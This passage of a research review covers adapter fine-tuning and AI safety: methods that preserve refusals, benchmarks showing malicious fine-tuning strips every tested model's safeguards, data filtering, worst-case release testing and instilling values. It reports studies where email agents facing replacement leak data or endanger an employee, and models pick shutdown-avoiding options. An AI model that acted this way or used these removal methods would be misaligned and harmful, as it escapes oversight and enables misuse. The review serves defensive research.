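Some people weaken that protection by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its support transcripts may remove some of the model's refusals without noticing, and would use a method that prevents this. Someone who wants help with crimes will deliberately try to remove the refusals until something works. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, treat these as separate threats. They point out that a defense applied during or after fine-tuning requires control over the fine-tuning. Such defenses can help honest users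 and companies that fine-tune models for customers, but they can't stop an attacker who has the weights.

### Adapters that protect refusals

An early method of this kind, from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, corrects an adapter after training and needs no extra data. It requires both the pretrained-only and the assistant version of a model. For each weight matrix, it computes the difference between the two:

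V = W_assistant − W_pretrained

V contains everything that assistant training changed. Hsu and colleagues assume that these changes include the model's safety, and that an adapter does damage when it moves the weights in other directions. They therefore build a projection matrix,

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Multiplying the adapter's update ΔW by C keeps the part that lies in the directions V uses and discards the rest.

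Projecting every layer could discard much of the new skill too, so the method replaces ΔW with CΔW only in layers where the two differ a lot. Suppose V used a single direction, and an adapter's update had length 3 along that direction and 4 at right angles to it. The similarity between the original and projected updates would be 3/5, or 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.35 used in one experiment, so the layer would keep its full update. With lengths of 1 and 4, the similarity would be 0.24, and the projection would remove everything but the part of length 1.

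Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with a rank-8 adapter on Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset. The attack success rate was 86.7% with plain LoRA and 6.7% after projection. They counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, which probably exaggerates the damage. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.25 with plain LoRA and 1.09 after projection. Since the plain LoRA average was only 2.25, many of the "successful" answers can't have been very harmful.

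They also mixed harmful examples into a dataset of dialogue summaries. Projecting about 11% of the layers cut the attack success rate from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary quality score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. When they trained on harmful examples alone and projected every layer, the model's scores for harm and general quality returned almost to those of its parent. The projection may have removed nearly all of the adapter's effect, which is not a problem when the adapter has learned nothing useful.

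The method would not alter an update that partly reversed assistant training, because a projection keeps movement in both directions along a line. This could matter in practice, since Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning moved assistants' activations back toward those of the pretrained-only model. V also mixes safety with everything else that assistant training teaches, such as the chat format.

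### Softer and stricter corrections

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, start from the same difference between the two models but shrink the suspect parts of an update instead of deleting them. They find the main directions that assistant training changed on both the input and the output side of each matrix. This splits an adapter's update into four blocks, according to whether each side lies within those directions. The block that lies within them on both sides stays as it is, and the method multiplies every other block by

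γ = 1 / (1 + E / E_ref)

where E is the block's size, measured as the sum of its squared entries. E_ref is the size of the untouched block plus 5% of the whole update. Suppose the untouched block has a size of 10 and the others have sizes of 60, 15 and 15. E_ref is then 15, so the largest block shrinks to a fifth of its strength and the other two to half. The more an update departs from the directions of assistant training, the more the method weakens it.

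The researchers trained adapters on 19,000 harmless examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe ones. With plain LoRA, the attack success rate for Llama 3.2 3B rose from 2.7% to 60.6%, and the correction brought it down to 1.7%. The model's score for following instructions was 73.6% before training, 83.0% with the plain adapter and 79.2% with the corrected one, so the correction removed about 40% of the gain. For Gemma 3 4B, the correction cut the attack success rate from 48.9% to 1.4% and slightly improved the task score.

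In the same experiment, Safe LoRA reduced Gemma's attack success rate to 4.0% but left Llama's at 62.1%. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used Safe LoRA's default threshold, and another value might have worked better on Llama. But an honest user who doesn't test for safety wouldn't know to change it.

*RefusalGuard* protects activations rather than weights. It trains small edits to the model's internal states in place of a LoRA adapter, with the loss

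L = L_task + λ‖P_ref δ‖²

Here δ is the edit, and P_ref picks out its component in the directions the parent model uses for refusal. The penalty discourages changes in those directions but not in others.

After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on harmless math problems, attacks succeeded 34% to 39% of the time with plain LoRA, depending on the test, and 3.5% to 5% of the time with RefusalGuard. Its math accuracy was 81.0% with LoRA and 79.3% with RefusalGuard. Training on medical questions or general instructions gave similar results, with RefusalGuard scoring about two points lower than LoRA on the task.

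The comparison with LoRA changes both the kind of fine-tuning and the penalty, but a separate experiment varied only the penalty. With λ at 0, the attack success rate was 41% and the task score was 78.1%. These figures were 12% and 77.2% with λ at 0.1, and 7% and 74.9% with λ at 0.5. The penalty therefore provides most of the protection, but a stronger penalty reduces accuracy more. The loss of accuracy was also larger in a stress test that trained the model on a few harmful examples. RefusalGuard kept attack success at or below 2%, but the model solved 67% of math problems, compared with 76% with plain LoRA.

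The strictest method is GuardSpace, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*. It tries to make the adapter inactive on harmful requests. The researchers feed a few hundred harmful prompts to the parent model and record the activations X that reach each layer. They then construct a matrix P that keeps only the directions these activations don't use, known as their null space, so that PX = 0. The trainable part of the layer becomes BAP, and for the recorded prompts

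BAPX = 0

However much A and B change during training, the layer treats these prompts exactly as it did before.

The guarantee covers the recorded prompts, and covers other prompts only to the extent that they produce similar activations. With 120 recorded prompts, a classifier flagged 24.8% of the model's answers to new harmful requests as unsafe. With more than about 220, it flagged 4% to 6%. GuardSpace also starts the adapter from the parts of the weights that matter least for harmful prompts, but this contributes little to safety. In one test, the unsafe rate was 3.6% with both components, 5.2% without this starting point and 52.0% without the projection.

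The table summarizes the main results. RefusalGuard's range covers three sets of harmful requests, and GuardSpace's first row is an average over three tasks.

| Method and parent | Training data | Unsafe, plain LoRA | Unsafe, protected | Task score, plain LoRA | Task score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSULoRA, Llama 3.2 3B | 5% harmful | 60.6% | 1.7% | 83.0% | 79.2% |
| CSULoRA, Gemma 3 4B | 5% harmful | 48.9% | 1.4% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
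| RefusalGuard, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless math | 34–39% | 3.5–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| GuardSpace, Llama 2 7B | 10% harmful | 40.5% | 2.4% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| GuardSpace, Llama 2 7B | Harmless math | 8.8% | 2.8% | 24.6% | 26.0% |

We can't rank the methods from these figures, because the papers use different models, data and judges. CSULoRA's rates, for example, come from a search for refusal phrases. All three papers also rely mainly on training data that contain harmful examples, the setting where plain LoRA looks worst. When the training data were only harmless math, GuardSpace had much less damage to prevent.

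Honest users can apparently keep most of the refusals that ordinary low-rank fine-tuning destroys, while losing a few points on the task or sometimes none. A developer that releases weights could also publish a method for preserving refusals, along with the projection matrices it needs. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could make the method compulsory. Neither step would hinder an attacker, who can use ordinary LoRA instead, so these methods shouldn't count as protection against deliberate misuse.

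### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training, done before a model's weights are released, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning fail even when the attacker controls the fine-tuning completely. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues surveyed 15 such defenses in *A Few Steps Further* (2026) and found two broad strategies. One is to make harmful behavior hard to learn, for example by training the model to keep refusing while its weights or activations are disturbed. The other is to let the model learn the behavior but make it lose its general abilities in the process, so that it is useless to the attacker.

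Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to compare models and defenses under the same conditions. They tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including pretrained-only models, assistants, and five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defenses. They tampered with each model in nine ways, some harmless in intent and some malicious.

The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, in which a judge scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are. They measured usefulness with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 training configurations and reported the most harmful result in which the model kept at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score. Without this limit, the search could select models that may comply with every request but are too damaged to help with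 much. When the researchers maximized harm alone, for instance, Qwen3 8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

All 21 models failed, with worst-case harm scores above 0.74 and their general abilities largely intact. Malicious training produced an average score of 0.81 with low-rank adapters and 0.82 with full fine-tuning. Adapters had appeared much less harmful than full fine-tuning when Guo and colleagues trained models on harmless data, but that advantage almost disappears when someone trains a model to be harmful and can choose the settings. A developer therefore gains nothing by assuming that attackers are limited to low-rank fine-tuning.

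TamperBench also compares assistants with pretrained-only models, which most experiments on refusals don't do. If refusals survived malicious fine-tuning, the assistants should end up much less harmful than their pretrained-only versions. Among undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, every average harmfulness score under malicious tampering was between 0.82 and 0.85, with or without assistant training. The Llama assistants refused about as often as their pretrained-only versions and gave better answers to harmful requests. The Qwen3 assistants were somewhat less harmful than their pretrained-only versions, averaging 0.76 compared with 0.84 at 4 billion parameters, so assistant training had at most a small lasting effect on them.

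The added defenses changed little. CRL left the average score under malicious tampering at 0.85, the same as for the undefended Llama model. TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But even before tampering, the TAR-defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. Malicious adapters brought Llama 3 70B to 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

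Some defenses did help against weaker threats. After harmless fine-tuning, CRL's average harm score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also tuned a defense called Booster against a much weaker attack, which used little training and very little harmful data. On Qwen3 8B, Booster reduced the harm score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defenses they tuned kept the score below 0.82 on any model. If these defenses don't damage the model, a developer might still use them to protect honest users, whose data may contain a few harmful examples by mistake.

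### Why resistance wears off

Defenses have to anticipate an attack that hasn't happened yet. Many do so by simulating one during training. In the notation of Zloczower and colleagues, the developer minimizes

L_def(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

where θ stands for the model's weights and θ′ for the weights after a simulated attack. L_align keeps the released model safe and useful, and R penalizes whatever the defender doesn't want to see after the attack, such as a harmful answer. If the simulated attack lasts for ten training steps, the developer has shaped the model's behavior over those ten steps and has no direct control over what happens later.

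Other defenses have similar limits. Some keep refusals stable under changes up to a certain size, some scramble the internal signals that harmful requests produce at the time of training, and some make the model lose ability as it learns harmful behavior. Enough further training can undo each defense, because nothing enforces it after release. The defender has to choose a defense before release, and the attacker can then decide how long to train. If models also tend to return to their pretrained behavior, as the theory of elasticity holds, the defender is at a further disadvantage.

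Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defenses on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They attacked each defended model with a low-rank adapter and measured its harmfulness and general ability throughout training. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.37 on StrongREJECT. In one setting for Llama 3.1 8B, the defenses made almost no difference by the end of training, when the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model scored 0.528.

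The count of 72 makes the defenses look more uniformly weak than they were, since the smallest increase was 0.02. A defense called VAA kept the harm score of one model, Zephyr 7B, at or below 0.07 throughout, but it also lowered the model's general ability at release from 66.4% to 42.5%. In other runs, the model became more harmful but less capable. Qwen3 8B with VAA ended with a harm score of 0.24, but its ability fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, so the attack was hardly a success.

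Each run used a single random seed. The attacks made only three passes through their data, so VAA might also have failed with more training. Earlier evaluations had found that simple methods could defeat several published defenses.

The number of harmful training steps a model withstands measures how long its safeguards delay an attacker. The value of that delay depends on what each step costs the attacker, and these runs were short and cheap. A useful evaluation would continue the attack well past the length the defense was designed for, measure general ability as well as harm, and attack an undefended copy in the same way. If the two copies end up performing alike, the developer should decide whether to release the model as if it never refused a request.

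### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because the model can already comply. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, removing its refusals wouldn't supply that knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this idea by filtering material related to biological threats out of the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on text about biological threats. This was more than ten times better than the comparison defenses, which were added after pretraining.

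Gaps in a model's knowledge will probably survive fine-tuning longer than trained refusals. Gröger and colleagues found that a few examples can bring out a trait the model already has, but a few entries from an arbitrary lookup table don't teach it the rest of the table. Refusal and compliance are both already in the model, so a few examples can probably shift it from one to the other, whereas an attacker who wants to restore missing facts has to find them and put them in the training data. A low-rank adapter also has limited room for new material, so rank may matter for restoring knowledge even though it hardly matters for removing refusals.

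Outside researchers still need to confirm the evidence for durability. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on tamper resistance often report defenses withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers found that the best defenses withstand several hundred. The researchers who built the filter reported the 10,000-step figure themselves. TamperBench can test filtered models, but its published results cover only defenses that rely on refusal.

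*Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, a limit that more training data can't fix. A search engine or a user with the right documents could restore some of what the filter had removed. The paper also found that circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests, could complement filtering here. But this kind of defense relies on post-training, and Hossain and colleagues found that two versions of it offered little protection against malicious fine-tuning.

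Filtering the pretraining data also protects only against misuse that depends on rare knowledge. It can't make a model honest or stop it from writing a threatening letter, because the ability to lie or threaten comes with learning ordinary language. Developers have to filter before pretraining, so if a finished model turns out to know too much, they would need to train a new one to use this safeguard.

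### Worst-case tests before release

Since fine-tuning may remove a model's refusals, developers can instead test how dangerous the model would be without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight reasoning model. The researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models on tests of dangerous abilities.

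The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below "High" capability, the company's threshold for serious risk. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what was available. OpenAI adds in the gpt-oss model card that one or more existing open models, without any special training, nearly matched it on most of the biology evaluations. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

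METR (2025), an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method. The review covered biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity, two of the three categories OpenAI tracks, but not whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

A worst-case test is more informative for a release decision than a refusal rate because it doesn't depend on the safeguards holding. If the model stays below the danger threshold after a determined effort to make it dangerous, it matters much less that its refusals are fragile, at least for the risks tested. If it crosses the threshold, the results from TamperBench and from Zloczower and colleagues give the developer little reason to think that tamper-resistant training would make release safe. The developer's remaining options are to keep the weights private or to train a new model without the dangerous knowledge.

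The test can still underestimate the risk. OpenAI had better training tools than most attackers, which makes its result more reassuring. But published weights stay available, and later attackers may have better methods and data than OpenAI had in 2025. Comparing a model with existing open models can also miss risk that builds up gradually. Each slightly more capable release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could lead to a dangerous model without any single release looking like a large advance.

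The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats worst-case fine-tuning tests as necessary before any open-weight release. It also recommends testing beyond fine-tuning, since people can merge a model with others, compress it or edit its weights directly. It warns that current safeguards typically fail across this range of modifications. Under this approach, the developer evaluates the released assistant and all the other models that people could plausibly make from its weights.

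## Using adapters to instill values

If one small adapter can remove a model's refusals, another might make the model more honest or more careful with its users. Developers have practical reasons to try this, since an adapter takes little compute to train and keeps the change separate from the rest of the model, where researchers can examine it by itself. Developers can also adjust the adapter's strength without further training, or switch it off if the change was a mistake.

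Changing the strength takes only multiplication and addition. If ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are two adapters' updates to the same weight matrix, the combined model uses

W′ = W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂

where the developer picks the strengths s₁ and s₂. A strength of 1 gives the adapter as trained, 0 switches it off and −1 reverses it. This is exact for the weights, but a language model as a whole isn't linear, so half the update needn't produce half the trait.

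*Personality Vector* (2025) describes an earlier version of this arithmetic. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of a model for a personality trait, subtracted the original model's weights from the copy's, and merged the difference into other models at adjustable strength.

### Personality traits as dials

*Persona Cartography* (July 2026) applied the idea to low-rank adapters, using the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, the researchers trained one adapter to amplify it and one to suppress it, on six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used a modified form of open character training in which the teacher model wrote both answers in each DPO pair, one in character and one out of character. Maiya and colleagues had used the parent's own answer as the rejected one.

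In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the ten adapters shifted its own trait more than the other traits. Across the six models, traits mostly rose or fell steadily with the adapter's strength, and the effects of combined adapters were roughly additive. Reversing the adapter that amplified neuroticism had about the same effect as applying the one that suppressed it. The traits remained strong even at rank 1, which fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that a constant push is enough to produce many traits.

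Some of these effects were useful. Gemma 3 27B writes increasingly desperate answers when given impossible puzzles, and these may end in pleas for help in capital letters. Suppressing neuroticism reduced this. In 15-turn conversations, a system prompt that lowered Llama's openness gradually lost its effect, while the adapter's effect remained stable.

Other effects would have been hard to guess from a trait's name. Llama refused fewer harmful requests when it was made less agreeable, though it might have been expected to refuse more, because the researchers' definition of agreeableness includes compliance as well as altruism. Amplifying agreeableness made jailbreaks less successful, but the model also refused more harmless requests. Adding the conscientiousness adapter largely solved this problem, even though that adapter alone had slightly increased jailbreak success.

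The training method also changed behavior independently of the trait being trained. The researchers trained a control adapter on a constitution with instructions not to vary any of the five traits. This adapter still made Llama much more likely to apologize when a user wrongly accused it of a mistake. The effect was almost as large as the agreeableness adapter's, so if the researchers had compared that adapter only with the parent model, they would have attributed to agreeableness a change that came largely from the training procedure.

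Applying adapters at high strength damages the model. Llama with five adapters mostly kept its general knowledge until their strengths added up to about 2, and larger models lost less. The researchers also tried a model trained only on text from before 1930, after rewriting the constitution as the self-description of "a correspondent of the year 1928". Asked how to resist a distracting habit, the model without an adapter recommended finding a counter-attraction, such as hunting and fishing if the habit was gambling. With the adapter that suppresses conscientiousness at 1.5 times normal strength, it complained at length that distraction irritated it. At double strength, its whole answer was "by not going back." Some of the other adapters for this model didn't shift the traits they targeted.

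Combining traits may be less reliable than these results suggest. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unpublished draft, describes a partial replication on Qwen3.5-4B. All ten adapters trained on *Persona Cartography*'s constitutions moved their target trait in the right direction, and eight moved it more than any other trait. But across ten mixtures of traits, the typical result differed by 53% from the sum of the adapters' separate effects. If that sum were 2 points, the error would be about 1 point. The draft covers one small model and 24 test scenarios, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

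### What removability implies

Adapters are easy to adjust, which is also the main argument against relying on them. Whoever holds the weights can leave the adapter out, reverse it or train another on top. Reversing it could be worse than removing it, since suppressing agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests. Someone who downloads an adapter meant to make a model kinder may therefore also have the means to make it more dangerous.

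Merging the adapter into the weights gives little protection. If the parent model is public, anyone can subtract its weights from the merged model's and recover the update, apart from rounding errors. *Personality Vector* uses a similar subtraction.

But people who hold the weights can also train away values that came from full fine-tuning, as the tests of tamper resistance showed for refusals. That takes data, computing power and some skill, whereas removing a separate adapter takes none of these. In an open-weight model, a value that exists only in an adapter is therefore closer to a default setting than to a safeguard.

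The argument is much weaker when a company runs the model on its own servers. Users can't access the adapter there, and the company may be glad that it can correct a badly chosen value. A server that loads different adapters for different customers can still load the wrong one by accident. Later training can also weaken the value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used documents to teach a model compassion for animals, and later training on unrelated instruction data weakened it.

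### A value or a manner of speaking

Even if nobody tampers with it, an adapter may change how a model talks without changing what it does. Maiya and colleagues' personas were much harder to recognize in emails that the models wrote as agents. The draft on Qwen3.5-4B offers a possible explanation. It examines what the introspection stage of character training added to each of its 134 adapters, which were trained for traits such as warmth and competence.

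Much of what the adapters had in common was a single direction in the weights. When the researchers moved the parent model along it, the model gave less advice and talked more about itself. The share of responses written in character and in the first person rose from 0% to 46%, including one that began "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now". The part of the update specific to each trait was weak. A judge could easily mistake the vivid voice of such answers for a strong disposition. Still, on eight of ten trait measures, adapters trained with both stages moved the judged behavior further than those trained with only the first, so the second stage, introspection, may have strengthened the traits too.

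Personality questionnaires have a similar problem, because an adapter that makes a model say yes more often can appear to change its personality. Before any adapter training, Qwen3.5-4B agreed with almost everything on a standard 44-item questionnaire. Its average rating was 4.0 on a scale where 3 is neutral, according to the project's website, *Personality in weight space*. Across the adapters, a model's general tendency to agree correlated with its neuroticism score at 0.72.

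In most of these tests, the model also gives up nothing by acting on the value. A value governs action if the model still follows it when it conflicts with an instruction, a reward or success at a task. Big Five traits are a poor test of this, because being talkative or imaginative rarely conflicts with any of these.

### Documents about how AI behaves

Developers can instead teach values before assistant training, so that the assistant is built from a model that already leans toward them. Tice and colleagues tested this by adding synthetic documents about AI systems to pretraining, then giving the models 4,174 scenario questions. Each offered an aligned choice and a misaligned one with some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before assistant training. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set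 of questions, but none were written for the second set.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned, covered questions | Misaligned, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The low rate on new questions suggests the model learned more than answers to particular scenarios. Adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI.

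Most of the advantage survived the later training, which consisted of about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Tice and colleagues found that the documents also work when added late. With 500 million tokens of them in the final 1% of pretraining, the misalignment rate after assistant training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as many tokens were spread throughout pretraining. The documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

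This later training was a fairly mild test. Its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic requests. It included no reinforcement learning, and little in it would have rewarded a model for seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The documents also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment, where the later data do push models toward misalignment.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents under harder conditions. Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI. They trained a second copy on documents about misbehaving AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics and code but no safety training.

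The three models still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though the gaps were smaller. Whether a model had been trained on text about good or bad AI made little difference on five of seven chat tests. The model trained on text about good AI did better on a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on text about bad AI did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The three models' average scores on agentic tasks did not differ significantly.

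OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents came too late. The documents may also have taught the models to recognize alignment tests, which would make even the positive results hard to interpret. The study still gives a reason not to judge an instilled value by questions that resemble the training documents.

### Teaching the reasons first

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught models the reasons for good behavior before showing them examples of it. They started with models that had only been pretrained, trained them on synthetic documents that discussed a model spec (a developer's description of how its model should behave), then fine-tuned them on conversations that followed the spec.

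In a simple demonstration, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were trained on text about different specs. One spec attributed a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed them to a liking for America. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example. The first copy came to prefer affordable art and transportation, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. The same examples can therefore instill different values in different parent models. This is a concern for anyone who reuses adapter training data, as are the behavioral couplings that Hahm and colleagues planted.

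In a more serious test, email agents discovered they were about to be replaced and could leak company data or endanger an employee to prevent it. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table shows how often the agents did something harmful.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 54% |
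| Fine-tuning with written reasoning, no spec documents | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The fine-tuning data contained only single-turn conversations, so the agent tasks were out of domain. Spec documents without the fine-tuning produced much worse results. The documents also helped less as the amount of fine-tuning data grew. At the largest scale, up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3 showed almost no harmful behavior even without the documents, provided its examples included reasoning.

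Li and colleagues also compared a spec that only listed rules with one that explained them. When trained on the rules alone, Qwen2.5 sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify harm, much as Khursheed and colleagues' models did when they called a shiv a small weapon. Adding explanations cut the rate of this reasoning from 20% to 2%, while adding more detail to the rules cut it to 12%.

In the agent tests, the later fine-tuning taught the same spec as the documents. The results therefore show that training on the documents first helps later training succeed, but not that the value would withstand training against it.

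### Values from the first token

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) began instilling values at the start of pretraining. They inserted a first-person reflection, averaging 53 tokens, into about 10% of the documents. Each reflection judged the preceding text by a constitution. A special marker introduced the reflections and, later, the assistant's answers. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Comparison models saw the reflections only in the last stage of pretraining or not at all. All the models had the same assistant training, on 300,000 conversations.

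The early reflections made models follow the constitution more closely. In moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, these models chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than models that saw the reflections late. With 1.7-billion-parameter models and a fifth as much text, the gap was only about 4 points. Against jailbreaks, late reflections worked at least as well as early ones.

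Minder and colleagues then trained the finished assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model became less aligned, but those with early reflections still scored higher on the constitution and the dilemmas. Refusals weakened much more than values did. The success rate of one set of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2% and restored most of the lost value alignment. Erasing the refusal direction destroyed refusals in every model, but, as with the chemistry training, the models with early reflections still scored higher on values.

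The researchers conclude that values lie deeper than refusals. Their results are some of the best evidence that one can change without the other, but they measured the two differently. For values, they compared the probabilities a model gave to multiple-choice options, while the jailbreak tests used full written answers. A model can favor the right option on a questionnaire and still act badly. The chemistry-trained models could no longer answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to change the scoring.

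The improvement on moral dilemmas also depended on the later training. Most of it appeared only when the assistant's training answers expressed the same persona as the reflections, and not when those answers were ordinary. But the model could express some of what it learned in pretraining without matching assistant examples. When the researchers removed every assistant example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model with early reflections still cited it at 21% of the usual rate on average, while the model without reflections never did.

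### Does training select a persona?

Minder and colleagues see their results as support for the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which post-training refines the Assistant, one of the characters learned in pretraining. If this hypothesis is right, a tiny adapter can change a persona because most of the persona already exists, but a value that no character in the pretraining text held will be hard to instill this way.

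Some of the evidence comes from a model trained on many versions of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model responded in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Other evidence comes from activations in pretrained-only models, which already have a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. In these models, the direction seems to represent helpful, professional people.

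Marks and colleagues say that behavior very unlike that of any person or character would count against the hypothesis. Possible examples include nonsense strings that make models comply with harmful requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 once saying that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect before correcting itself. The researchers attribute such cases to a model playing its character badly, as an author who believes that water boils at 50°C might write a chemist who says so. That is plausible, but if every odd behavior can be explained this way, no behavior could refute the hypothesis.

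A goal that stays the same whichever character the model plays would be harder to explain away, since it would suggest a source of agency outside the Assistant. The same is true of evidence that the representations behind an assistant's values mostly form during post-training. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that some representations are new in post-training, and that current tools may find the older ones more easily.

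The most relevant test would be to remove a value from the pretraining text and then try to instill it with an adapter. Minder and colleagues claim that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining", but they tried only one kind of assistant training on fairly small models, so their experiments don't establish this. Anthropic, where Marks and colleagues work, is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure how much of their behavior it explains.

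### Tests for an instilled value

A developer who trains an adapter to make a coding agent honest about its failures should compare it with three baselines before claiming success: the parent model, the parent model with a system prompt that asks for honesty, and a control adapter trained in the same way on a neutral constitution. If the control does as well, the training procedure caused the change. If the prompt does as well, the adapter needs another advantage, such as keeping the model honest when a user tells it to ignore its principles.

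The developer should then test the agent on tasks where honesty puts it at a disadvantage. For example, the developer could give it a program it can't fix and tell it that only passing results count. The score should depend on whether the agent's report matches the test log, however sincere the report sounds. If the developer needs an AI judge, it shouldn't be the model that taught the adapter. Rewriting all the answers in one plain style before judging would help to separate conduct from tone.

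A convincing comparison requires many tasks. By Kaplan's formula, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two models that are honest about half the time requires roughly 1,570 independent answers from each. The tasks should go beyond programming to include questions on subjects such as a delayed parcel or a doubtful medical source. The developer should run them with reasoning on and off, and should also test the same models for refusals, flattery and general ability, because an adapter for one trait can change others. If customers will adjust the adapter's strength or combine it with other adapters, the developer has to test those versions too.

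To find out whether the value lasts, the developer should train the adapted model further, once on unrelated data and once on data that rewards false reports. To calculate persistence as Plaut did, the developer also has to give the same further training to the parent model without the adapter.

If the weights will be public, the developer should also test the model with the adapter removed and with its sign reversed, since some people will run it that way.
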